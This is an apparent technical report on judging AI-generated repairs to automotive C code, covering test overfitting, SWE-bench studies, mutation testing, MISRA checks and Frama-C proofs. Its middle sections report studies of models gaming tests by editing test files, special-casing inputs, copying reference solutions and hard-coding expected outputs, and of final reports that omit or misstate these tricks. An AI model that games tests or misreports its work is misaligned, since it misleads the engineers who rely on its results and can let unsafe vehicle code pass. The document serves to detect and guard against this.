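### Seven steps for judging a repair

1. Reproduce the fault on the unrepaired program. The engineer sets both cars to 100 km/h, 40 metres apart, and sees the program stop. The test needs the right result, here no braking, because Repair A would pass a test that only looks for an error. This step catches tests that could never fail, and faults that appear only in some builds. In C, for example, floating-point division by zero normally gives infinity, which is not below 1.5, while whole-number division by zero has no defined result.
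2. State the cause in one sentence before reading the repair. "The divisor can be zero" explains only the error. "The code calculates a time to collision when the cars are not approaching each other" also predicts trouble at negative closing speeds, which the engineer can confirm with one run. This step catches a diagnosis that covers only the symptom.
3. Read the change against that cause. Repair A picks a value for one input and leaves the cause in place. Repair B changes the divisor for every input, including those that worked. This step catches symptom fixes, and also edits to tests, thresholds or unrelated code.
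4. Rerun all earlier tests. This step catches damage to behaviour that used to work. Here the earlier tests are the first two rows of the table, and all three repairs pass them because both use a positive closing speed.
5. Run tests the model never saw. Repair A fails in steady following, and Repair B fails when the car ahead pulls away. This step catches repairs that fit only the tests the model could see.
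6. Search for similar faults. The collision warning may contain a copy of the same formula, and a function that divides the gap by the car's own speed will fail at a standstill. This step catches partial repairs.
7. Trace the change to a requirement. The original requirement covers only the time to collision, so nobody has asked for Repair C's minimum-gap check. This step catches unrequested functions.

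The minimum-gap check is sensible, since a car at 100 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.14 seconds. But it also slows the car when another driver cuts in closely and accelerates away. The person responsible for the requirements must either approve and document the check or have it removed. The last row of the table assumes they approved it. Without that decision, the row has no required result and nobody can call Repair C correct.

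A repair can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches, or code changes, that three AI tools had written for open-source Python projects. All had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports. One report concerned SymPy, a mathematics library that sometimes rejected valid points because it wrongly judged their coordinates to be imaginary. The cause was a faulty check for whether the imaginary part was zero. Instead of correcting the check, the tool's patch switched it off in the mode where the error occurred, so SymPy began to accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates. In vehicle code, a model could similarly disable a sensor's plausibility check because it keeps raising an error.

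The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' tests, 68 of the 877 patches failed, which is why step 4 requires running every earlier test. They also inspected a sample of 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix and judged 22 to be definitely wrong. Eleven of the 22 had broken something else, six had repaired only part of the fault, three contained irrelevant changes, and two had plain coding errors.

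Steps 2 and 3 depend on a person reading the code, and people disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 automatic repairs, with five developers judging each repair. All five agreed on only 118 of them. None of the developers had worked on the original projects, so reviewers who know the vehicle may do better. But for an ASIL C or D function, one reviewer's approval is weak evidence without the tests in steps 4 and 5.

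The engineer should also confirm that each test ran. Wu and colleagues report that correcting the program that reads the test logs changed 79 verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, even though the patches and tests stayed the same.

### Reading a passing result

Suppose 5% of a model's candidate programs are correct, every correct one passes the tests, and 2% of the wrong ones also pass. Out of 1,000 candidates, all 50 correct ones and 19 of the 950 wrong ones pass, so 50 of the 69 passing candidates, or about 72%, are correct. If weaker tests let through 10% of the wrong candidates, 95 wrong ones pass and the share of passing candidates that are correct falls to 34%.

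If a share c of the candidates is correct, every correct candidate passes, and a share w of the wrong ones also passes, then a passing candidate is correct with probability c / (c + (1 − c)w).

| Candidates that are correct | 2% of wrong ones pass | 10% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 34% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

A better model therefore makes a passing test result more trustworthy, even if the tests stay the same. But c is the model's success rate on this particular task, not its average on a benchmark, and it may be zero if the prompt lacks a necessary fact.

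Retries do not change these percentages. This holds, for example, when a loop generates independent candidates until one passes, if 5% of candidates are correct and 2% of wrong ones pass.

| Most tries allowed | Chance that something passes | Chance that the loop returns a wrong program | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 72% |
| 10 | 51% | 14% | 72% |
| 50 | 97% | 27% | 72% |

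Making more repair attempts raises the chance that some program passes the tests, without making that program more likely to be correct. A second set of tests can give better evidence of correctness. If the new tests let through 10% of the remaining wrong programs, and their gaps are unrelated to those of the first set, the chance that a passing program is correct rises from 72% to 96%.

Attempts in a real repair loop are not independent, which can make a pass weaker evidence that the program is correct. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) covers 449 tasks in which a model revised its code until it passed tests written by another AI system. Hidden tests were then used to check the final code. Wu and colleagues report the figures below for the two models, both of which are now old.

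| Model | Passed the visible tests at first | Of these, failed the hidden tests | Passed the visible tests after revision | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (22%) | 251 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33%) | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Revision gave each model 22 more passing patches. Assuming the patches that passed at first stayed the same, 14 of Claude's 22 new patches and 13 of GPT-4o's were wrong. A pass that came only after revision was therefore much weaker evidence of correctness than a pass on the first attempt. An engineer should record how many rounds a repair took and review patches that passed only after revision more strictly.

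### Passing repairs that were wrong

Before language models, automated repair programs of the early 2010s made many small edits to faulty code and kept a version that passed the tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues objected that researchers were using the same tests to build repairs and to grade them. They graded repairs of small student programs with a second set of tests and found overfitting, where code passes the tests used to build it but fails other tests of the same requirements. Repairs built with better tests did better on the second set. Beginners' own repairs overfitted too.

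Wu and colleagues discuss an early collection of 1,988 repairs that passed their tests, of which only 83, or about 4%, were correct. In another early case, researchers were repairing the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code, and the test set-up used the repaired interpreter to help judge its own tests.

Language models write much better candidate patches, but wrong ones still pass the tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches written by an agent using GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong yet passed. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of passing patches failed the developers' other tests. Their own comparison tests showed that 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix, and they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The estimate is rough, since they could not tell whether 51 of the 77 inspected patches were correct,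 often because the problem report was too vague about what the program should do.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the top system's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, a program had to pass a password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed although they would fail on a password stored as a number. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had wrong logic and 35, like Repair B, handled the main case but missed others.

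The later studies used more thorough tests, which find more faults in the same code, so these percentages do not show that newer models are worse. Stricter tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, a patch could pass their new tests only if it matched some detail of the developers' own solution, and they corrected those tests before counting.

SWE-bench covers Python libraries, so none of the figures is an estimate for ECU code. But the libraries' developers wrote its tests to confirm particular fixes, not to separate good fixes from bad ones, and tests in vehicle projects may have the same weakness.

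### Models that special-case or alter tests

Overfitting can happen without any trick, whereas in test gaming the model makes a test pass in a way that no reasonable reading of the requirement allows. Suppose a test wrongly expects full braking at exactly 1.5 seconds, when the requirement is for full braking only below 1.5 seconds. The model should report the conflict. It would be gaming the test if it instead edited the test, or added a line that requests full braking when the gap is exactly 30 metres and the closing speed is exactly 20 m/s.

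To measure how often models game tests, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests so that they contradicted the written task. No solution that followed the task could pass, so every pass meant that the model had gamed the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was changed in each, but only 2.9% of short programming problems. To pass, models edited tests, wrote special cases for particular inputs, redefined what "equal" means, or counted calls so that the same input could give two different answers.

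The exact percentages are doubtful. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test files. *EvilGenie* (2025) points out that many of the counted models had corrected a test that was wrong, which violated their instructions but was arguably helpful. It also found gaming on tasks that the models could have solved honestly.

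Newer models still do it, at very different rates. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to change the test file, but also said that the team would accept the task when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts, some under added pressure or with a warning that an auditor would review the changes.

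| Model | Attempts that gamed the test | Of these, edited the test file | Of these, clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros do not show that the Claude models are safe in general. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on impossible versions of short programming problems, and it passed 39 of 180 (22%) by special-casing the faulty test. Opus 5.5 did so in 2.8% of its attempts and Haiku 5.5 in 1.7%. Because Sonnet 5.5 scored 0% in the other study, a carmaker can't assume that a rate measured with one set of tasks and instructions will hold for its own project.

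An agent may also find the answer instead of working it out. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) audited 3,810 passing runs and often found that the agent had read the reference solution in the project's version history. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it confirmed such violations on 73% of the compared tasks for Claude Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions differed between models, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that developers can reduce this behaviour.

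Several precautions against gaming the tests take little effort. Ozer and Nti added an instruction to leave a test failing and explain the conflict if the test contradicts the specification. With that instruction, the seven models did not game the tests in any of 280 attempts. Zhong and colleagues gave models a way to stop and ask for a person, which cut GPT-5's rate of gaming on contradictory tests from 54% to 9% but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from writing special cases to pass them. A project can use all three precautions and restore the original tests before judging the result.

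### Tests that separate right from wrong

Hidden tests are based on the requirements, and the project withholds both the tests and their results from the model until it has chosen a candidate. If the project reports a failure to the model, that test is no longer hidden and needs to be replaced with a new one. Hidden tests should also combine conditions that the visible tests cover separately, such as a car that cuts in, brakes and then pulls away.

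*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used that design for 30 large programs. Visible tests checked each feature alone, and hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

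Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the features worked individually but did not share information. This trend favours small ECU functions, but not an agent that writes a whole module. Showing the agents more tests narrowed the gap from 35 to 9 points for a database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

Hidden tests can also miss wrong solutions. *EvilGenie* found some gamed programs that passed all of them, so an engineer needs a way to check the tests too. In mutation testing, a tool creates mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate fault each, and checks that every mutant fails at least one test. For Repair C, one mutant could change 1.5 to 2.0 and another could delete the condition that the closing speed must be positive. The first two tests in the braking table detect neither mutant, although together they execute every line of the unrepaired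 function. The test at exactly 1.5 seconds detects the first mutant, and the test with the car pulling away detects the second.

Yu and colleagues took this further by having a language model write whole patches that looked right and passed the existing tests but were wrong. They then generated tests to reject these patches, called mutants. Their first generated tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had executed raised the number only to 198, while tests against the mutants raised it to 251. A vehicle project already has such mutants if it keeps its rejected repairs. Repairs A and B are good mutants for checking any later version of the braking tests.

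Some mutants change the code without changing its behaviour. No test can or should reject these, so a person has to set them aside, which takes time. But a test suite that fails to reject realistic wrong repairs is a poor basis for accepting a new repair, and suites written by models often have this flaw. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates test suites by whether they accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. According to Wu and colleagues, its best set-up reproduced the original fault on 59% of tasks but sorted all the sample patches correctly on only 9%.

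Property-based testing replaces individual expected results with a rule that must hold for every input. A tool then generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For the braking function, one rule is that a higher closing speed must never lead to weaker braking if the gap and the car's own speed stay the same. At a gap of 40 metres, Repair A requests full braking at a closing speed of 0 m/s but none at 1 m/s, and Repair B requests full braking at −2 m/s but none at 2 m/s. Both break the rule, and the tester can detect this without knowing the right threshold.

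Test results can depend on how the tool picks inputs. If it picks closing speeds from −30 to 30 m/s in steps of 0.25, 1,000 random tests have about a 98% chance of including a zero. If it picks numbers with many decimal places, it will almost never pick exactly zero, and Repair A may pass. Testers should therefore add zeros, limits and missing values by hand. They also need ordinary tests, because a function that never brakes satisfies the rule.

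Comparison with a reference implementation works like back-to-back testing, but with a trusted program in place of a diagram. The reference could be a slow, simple version written by a specialist, or the last released version of the function. An old version must not serve as the reference for inputs it handled wrongly, because tests based on its output would preserve the fault. The unrepaired braking function was correct for positive closing speeds, so it can serve as the reference there. At those speeds, Repair A matches it, and so does Repair C when the gap is at least 5 metres. Any other difference at those speeds would reveal a side effect of the repair.

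A difference between a repaired program and the reference is worth investigating, but it is not necessarily a fault. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, Repair B calculates 1.499925 seconds and brakes, while the reference calculates 1.5 seconds and does not. That discrepancy is far too small to matter on the road, so the project has to set a tolerance and explain it.

Comparing the text of two repairs is even less reliable. In one set of 177 correct patches that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 differed from the developers' own code. A repair of the braking function could avoid division and request full braking when the gap is smaller than 1.5 times the closing speed. That product is never positive at zero or negative closing speeds, so the car doesn't brake. This code looks nothing like Repair C but makes the same decision about full braking.

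Unlike a formal proof, all these methods run the program on a limited number of inputs.

### Using the model's explanation

A model's explanation of its repair is weak evidence that the repair is correct, because the explanation can repeat the model's misreading of the task. Tests that the model writes itself have the same weakness. For example, a model can convincingly explain Repair A by saying that the function now returns a safe default instead of dividing by zero. That explanation is accurate except for its claim that the default is safe.

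A model's report can also be accurate but omit that the code violates the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, correctly reported that all five tests passed. Ozer and Nti examined 467 attempts in which a model had gamed a test. The model recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in its reasoning in 97% of them, but explained it clearly in its final report in only 30%. In another 22%, the report stated or implied that the code followed the specification.

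A model's stated confidence in a repair adds little unless the project has checked its earlier confidence figures against whether those repairs were correct. If a model labeled 100 repairs "95% certain" and 72 of them were correct, its next "95%" can be treated as roughly 72%. This estimate applies only to similar tasks.

Asking for a report is still worthwhile. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not mention their special-casing without being asked in any of 52 cases. When Ghosh asked for a final report on what had changed and why, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cases, including three by Haiku 5.5. Such an admission is good reason to reject the repair. A report that discloses no special case is much weaker evidence that the repair is correct. Gemini, for example, gave no clear explanation in any of its 120 attempts.

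The explanation helps a reviewer most when it makes claims that can be checked. The engineer can ask the model for the cause of the fault, the requirement behind each changed line, the inputs it did not test and any test it could not pass legitimately. If the model explains Repair B by claiming that the divisor can no longer be zero, a reviewer can refute that claim with a single run at −0.001 m/s.

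## Checking coding rules and proving the code against a specification

Running the function at −0.001 m/s tests only one input. Some tools examine the source code without running it, and some of their results hold for every input. A compiler or a MISRA C checker needs no information about the function's purpose, but this limits what it can find. A proof tool needs a precise statement of what the function must do, and someone has to make sure that statement is correct.

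### What compilers and rule checkers can find

A compiler checks that the code follows the grammar of C, that every name is declared and that the types are compatible. Passing these checks is weak evidence that the code works, as the EmbedGym results showed.

MISRA C prohibits some code that compilers accept. Its Rule 15.6, for example, requires braces around the body of every `if`. Suppose a programmer omits them and indents two lines under "if the hood is open", the first to log the event and the second to switch the wipers off. C applies the condition only to the first line, so the second switches the wipers off even when the hood is closed. The compiler accepts this code, possibly with a warning, but a MISRA checker reports a violation.

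Amilon and colleagues explain that a tool can usually check a MISRA "rule" from the code alone, while a "directive" may need other information, such as the project's requirements. They add that projects must follow MISRA's mandatory guidelines without exception but may deviate from required ones if they justify it. Advisory guidelines are recommended practice.

LDRA's *MISRA C 2012 Compliance Matrix* (2023) lists a required directive that is very important for vehicle code, which is that a program must check the validity of values from external sources. A tool may be able to find a sensor value that the code never checks, but it can't determine whether a check is correct. For example, code that accepts only 0 or 1 from the hood switch would pass the tool's check even if it reversed their meanings.

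### How well generated code follows MISRA

The baseline that later work cites is now dated. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, used one prompt to ask five free chatbots for checksum functions fully compliant with MISRA C++. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and a commercial checker, PC-lint Plus, found 13 to 67 violations in each. These counts are a poor measure of danger because 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data, and DeepSeek's program, which had the fewest violations, did not compile. Umer also used the 2008 rules for C++, not MISRA C.

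*Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* reports a larger experiment, which tested four models on 26 tasks against the 2023 C++ rules, with 20 runs per condition. When the prompt contained no special instructions, the code had 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines. Most broke an advisory rule against using the standard names for integer types. Adding short instructions on the three, five or ten rules that each model broke most often cut violations by 44% to 83%. GPT-5 and o3 got down to about four per thousand lines. In two of the conditions, however, significantly fewer programs passed their functional tests.

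There is less evidence about MISRA C itself. In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Öztop (2026) had six tools write two C functions three times each in December 2025. One calculates a common checksum. The other, COBS, encodes a message so that it contains no zero bytes, which requires careful memory handling.

| Tool | Violations per checksum program | Violations per COBS program | COBS programs that worked at first |
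|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

On the harder task, the code with the fewest violations also failed most often. Three programs per tool are far too few to rank the tools, and the report's text and references give different versions of Gemini as the one tested. But the result is still a reason not to treat a clean MISRA report as a sign that code works.

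Of the 132 COBS violations, 68 were of an advisory rule that a function should have only one exit. Only three involved pointer arithmetic that could produce an invalid address, which is much more serious. All three were in decoders that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had added without being asked.

Handwritten code doesn't always pass MISRA checks either. Cppcheck, an open-source checker, found six violations of required rules in a gearbox module that Scania's engineers had written, including four missing pairs of braces. Amilon and colleagues attribute this to Scania's own adaptations of the rules, which permit some constructs that MISRA restricts. A project should therefore configure the checker for its own approved deviations before comparing generated code with handwritten code. It should also rerun the functional tests after every MISRA fix, because a model that rearranges a function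 to give it a single exit can change what the function does.

### Proving a wiper function step by step

Deductive verification expresses the claim that code meets its contract as formulas, then tries to prove them. The open-source platform Frama-C does this for C programs with contracts written in a notation called ACSL. *CASP* (Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the main clauses of these contracts. A `requires` clause states what must hold when the function is called, an `assigns` clause lists the memory it may change, and an `ensures` clause states what must hold when it returns.

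The function below is a C version of the wiper task that Pavel and colleagues used. The contract is in the comment at the top.

```c
/*@ assigns \nothing;
    ensures hood_open != 0 ==> \result == WIPER_OFF;
*/
int wiper_command(int hood_open, int request)
{
    int command = request;
    if (hood_open != 0) {
        command = WIPER_OFF;
    }
    return command;
}
```

The arrow means "implies", and `\result` is the value the function returns. Under the contract, the function may not change anything else in memory, and the command must be "off" whenever the hood is open.

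1. Frama-C starts from the `ensures` clause and works backwards through the code. For each statement, it calculates the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition that must hold before the statement for the clause to hold afterwards.
2. The result is a proof obligation, a formula that must be true for all inputs. Here the `if` creates two cases. With the hood open, the code has just set the command to "off", so the formula reduces to "off equals off". With the hood closed, the clause demands nothing.
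3. Frama-C passes the obligation to automatic provers such as Alt-Ergo and Z3. A prover searches for values that would make the formula false and tries to show that there are none.
4. If the provers succeed with every obligation, the code meets the contract for every possible input.

Frama-C has an option that adds proof obligations for errors such as division by zero and integer overflow. This option would have caught the error in Repair B of the braking function, which added 0.001 m/s to the closing speed before dividing. In C code that stores speeds as whole millimetres per second, the divisor becomes the closing speed plus 1, and Frama-C would generate the obligation that this sum is never zero. The sum is zero when the closing speed is −1 mm/s, so the proof would fail even if no tester had thought of that value.

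An unproved obligation does not necessarily mean that the code is wrong.

| Reason | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The code is wrong | The `if` tests for a closed hood, so the driver's request gets through when the hood is open | Repair the code |
| The contract is wrong | A clause demands "off" whenever the car is standing still, which nobody intended | Ask the person responsible for the requirements to correct it |
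| A fact is missing | The code calls a helper function without a contract, so Frama-C knows nothing about its result | Write a contract for the helper and prove that too |
| The prover ran out of time | The formula is true but involves a lot of arithmetic | Allow more time, try another prover or simplify the code |

For acceptance, the engineer should treat all four in the same way: the code has not been shown to meet its contract.

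### The program that never wipes

Frama-C would also prove that a function consisting only of `return WIPER_OFF;` meets the contract, because a function that always returns "off" does so when the hood is open. The contract accurately translates the requirement, but nobody specified that the wipers should otherwise work.

The missing clause is:

```c
ensures hood_open == 0 ==> \result == request;
```

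The function that never wipes now fails the proof. When the hood is closed, the proof requires "off" to equal the driver's request, which is false whenever the driver requests wiping. The original function satisfies both clauses, which together determine the result for every input.

A requirement for Scania's trucks has the same form. *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) prints one of 17 ACSL specifications for a brake-light module. The code must enable the brake lights if the supply voltage is not low and the truck is in normal operation or a limited emergency mode. Code that always enables the lights would satisfy this specification taken alone. The other 16 may well rule that out, but a reviewer has to check the whole set, because each specification can look right on its own.

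Engineers can look for such gaps by writing wrong programs on purpose, like the mutants used to check tests. For the wipers, they could write one program that never wipes, another that ignores the hood and a third that always chooses the slow speed. If Frama-C proves that any of them meets the contract, the contract lacks a clause. Patil and colleagues also looked for gaps by comparing generated code with Scania's handwritten code, using a tool that attempts to prove that two programs behave identically. The tool may also fail on equivalent programs whose structure differs too much, so engineers can use a failure only as a sign of where to look.

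### What the completed contract leaves open

The contract describes a single call. It does not guarantee that the scheduler makes that call every 10 milliseconds or that the function finishes in time, so engineers have to measure both on the ECU. For a counter, Frama-C can prove how many calls occur before a warning appears, but not how long those calls take.

Stale data is more dangerous because nothing in the function looks wrong. Suppose the hood switch stops sending messages while the hood is closed, and the owner then opens it. The function still receives "closed" and passes on the driver's request, as the contract requires. Preventing this requires another input that shows whether the hood signal is current, and a contract clause for when it isn't.

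That clause requires the same choice between two hazards that arises when a hood switch falsely reads "open" on the motorway. The present contract gets that case wrong, because its first clause requires the command "off" and the proof guarantees that the code sends it. Ignoring the hood signal above walking pace would help only while the speed signal is up to date.

The contract also assumes that any value other than 0 means "open". If the car's switch sends 0 for "open", the code will be wrong even though it has been proved to meet the contract. The proof also cannot show that the mechanism stops when it receives `WIPER_OFF`. In their trial, Patil and colleagues replaced calls to the ECU's database with ordinary variables, so the proofs did not cover whether the code read the right signals. Amilon and colleagues kept the calls and wrote contracts for the database functions. This is closer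 to the real software, but the proof depends on those contracts being accurate.

Before anyone relies on the proof, the project therefore needs a specialist's list of signals, as it does for an unfamiliar task, with a maximum age for each signal.

### Scania's trials with generated modules

Engineers proved properties of truck software before language models could write it. In *Deductive Functional Verification of Safety-Critical Embedded C-Code* (2017), Gurov, Lidström and colleagues described how they formalized the requirements for a safety-critical Scania module and verified its C code.

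Patil and colleagues proposed a framework for this called spec2code. Engineers write the requirements in prose and in ACSL, and a model writes the code. Tools called critics, including a compiler and Frama-C, then accept the code or return feedback. The first trial left out the feedback and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on three modules, whose original versions had 150 to 400 lines. Some of the generated code still met its formal specification. No proof in the trial could have revealed a reversed switch or a late signal, so testing remains necessary, although the researchers suggest that formal verification eliminates the need for it.

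*VeCoGen (2024)* added a repair loop. The tool starts from a given contract and returns compiler and verifier errors to the model until the proof succeeds. It solved 13 of 15 competitive programming problems, which shows that models can write code that meets a good contract. However, these problems come with exact statements, and carmakers may not have contracts that good.

Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial on vehicle code, reported in *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification*. They tested ten models on three industrial modules, using four types of prompt that varied in whether they included a worked example and whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning.

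| Module | Programs that passed functional verification | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 540 of 800 | 67.5% |
| B | 59 of 800 | 7.4% |
| C | 46 of 800 | 5.8% |

The totals combine results from strong and weak models. If each model wrote 80 programs per module, the 59 successes could mean that one model succeeded about three times out of four while the rest always failed, or that every model succeeded about 7% of the time. A carmaker would draw opposite conclusions from the two cases. The totals do show that success on one module does not reliably predict success on another, even within one company's software.

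Many programs also met the company's structural requirements. The programs that broke them usually read an input or wrote an output more than once per cycle, or gave a variable a wider scope than it needed. If the hood signal changes between two reads in the same cycle, the function could treat the hood as closed in one line and open in the next. A proof that treats the signal as a fixed variable would miss this error.

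A plausible reason for such a spread between modules is that some store more information from one cycle to the next. Of the two modules in Amilon and colleagues' trial, the gearbox module blocks two valves when the engine could overspeed, using only the current inputs. The steering-fluid module raises or lowers a timer at each call, so that a brief disturbance does not trigger a warning, and it treats the first call after start-up differently. Its prose requirements were also poor, and the researchers struggled to formalise them.

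Both handwritten modules passed functional verification, with 86 and 80 obligations proved in 15 and 8 seconds. The generated versions fared differently.

| Module | Model | Functional proof | MISRA check | Interface check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (two versions) | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Gearbox | GPT-4o | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (two versions) | Timed out | Failed | Passed |
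| Steering fluid | GPT-4o | Timed out | Failed | Passed |

Only Claude's gearbox code passed every check. It had fewer violations of the standard MISRA rules than the production code, which had six. The researchers call the trial preliminary. They report only a representative selection of runs, so the table does not give a success rate.

The timeouts don't show whether the generated steering-fluid code was wrong. Frama-C finished checking the handwritten version in 8 seconds but didn't finish any of the generated versions within the ten-minute limit. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o's version had 83 lines and the handwritten one had 88. Missing or weak contracts for helper functions may have contributed, since Frama-C normally needs a contract for each helper, and the handwritten module had no helpers.

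Nearly all this evidence comes from Scania and researchers who work with it. Other carmakers' code may be harder to prove correct than Scania's modules, which have a simple structure.

### Calls that a functional proof can overlook

A function can meet its contract and still call something it shouldn't. Amilon and colleagues give the example of a small monitor that switches a warning on when a timer reaches 10 and off when it reaches 0. In the faulty version, the call that should switch the warning off has one wrong letter, `xmon_warn_write` instead of `tmon_warn_write`, so it writes to another module's data. The code still compiles because both functions exist. Functional verification can miss such a call if it doesn't affect anything the contract mentions.

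The researchers therefore wrote 17 rules for how a module may interact with others. For example, a module may call only the outside functions on an approved list, and in the approved order. It must not share data through global variables, use function pointers or read a stored variable before giving it a value. An engineer writes the approved functions and their order in a short interface contract, separate from the ACSL.

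A Frama-C extension called VerNFR checks most of these rules. It detects the misspelled call because `xmon_warn_write` is not on the list. It does not yet check the order of calls, so a reviewer or a test has to check that. For example, the faulty monitor also omits the call that sets up its warning signal, and VerNFR would pass the monitor if that were its only fault.

The models did well on the interface rules. All the versions in the table passed VerNFR, including some written without the interface contract. The prompt still contained the header files, whose function names suggested what to call. The contract is still necessary because it gives the checker the approved list to compare the calls with.

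### When a model writes the contract too

Writing contracts is slow, so researchers have also used models to write them. The models had few examples to learn from. Hertzberg and colleagues searched 25.7 million C files and found ACSL in 2,958, about one in 8,700. Of the 1,180 self-contained files, only 292 verified without changes. ACSL itself is therefore close to an unfamiliar domain for models, though newer ones handle it much better.

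*AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) generates contracts from existing code. The tool extracts the code's arithmetic, loops and possible results, asks a model for a contract, and revises it when Frama-C can't prove it. With Gemini 3, Frama-C fully proved its contracts for 96% of 604 programs. Simpler methods can still compete when a model has only one attempt. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) found that contracts from a rule-based script verified more reliably than those from GPT-5.2 and two other models, though simple contracts are also easier to prove.

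A high proof rate is not evidence that these contracts are correct. The tool takes the possible results from the code, so a fault in the code becomes a clause in the contract. For example, given Repair A of the braking function, the tool could produce the clause "if the closing speed is zero, request full braking". Frama-C would prove the clause, but the car would still brake hard in steady traffic.

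A `requires` clause can also hide a fault. Zhou and colleagues ask the model for conditions that rule out inputs leading to run-time errors, such as division by zero. For the unrepaired braking function, one such condition is that the closing speed is never zero. The proof then succeeds without any change to the code. Frama-C checks the condition wherever other analysed code calls the function, but a call from a scheduler outside that code goes unchecked, and the function will still divide by zero on the road when the closing speed is zero. An engineer should read every `requires` clause on an entry function as a claim about the vehicle and ask what makes it true.

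The risk is greatest when one model writes both the code and the contract. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this from a prose requirement. A model writes the C code and then a contract for it, and the system combines and changes the candidates over several rounds. Each candidate gets one point if Frama-C accepts its syntax and another if the proof succeeds. The search stops when a candidate earns both points. With its best model, the system verified 90% of its programs, and 88% when the requirement described only the purpose of the code.

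That score does not measure whether the contract matches the requirement. The wiper function that never wipes would earn both points and end the search if it were paired with the contract that has only the first clause. So would a program and a contract that both treat 0 as "open". A contract that places no conditions on the code would also score two. A system that selects for successful proofs may therefore favour contracts that are easy to prove.

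In SynVer (Mukherjee and Delaware, 2024), the user supplies the top-level specification, one model writes the C code, and a second model helps to build a proof that the proof assistant Rocq checks. This is safer than letting a model write the specification, because neither model can weaken it to make a wrong program pass.

Models can still write the contracts inside a module. Frama-C can't prove a helper whose contract is false, and it can't prove the entry function if a helper's contract is too weak. Either mistake delays the proof but does not cause a wrong program to pass. In *Preguss (2025)*, a proposal for large programs, static analysis locates possible run-time errors, and a model writes the contracts needed to rule them out across many functions.

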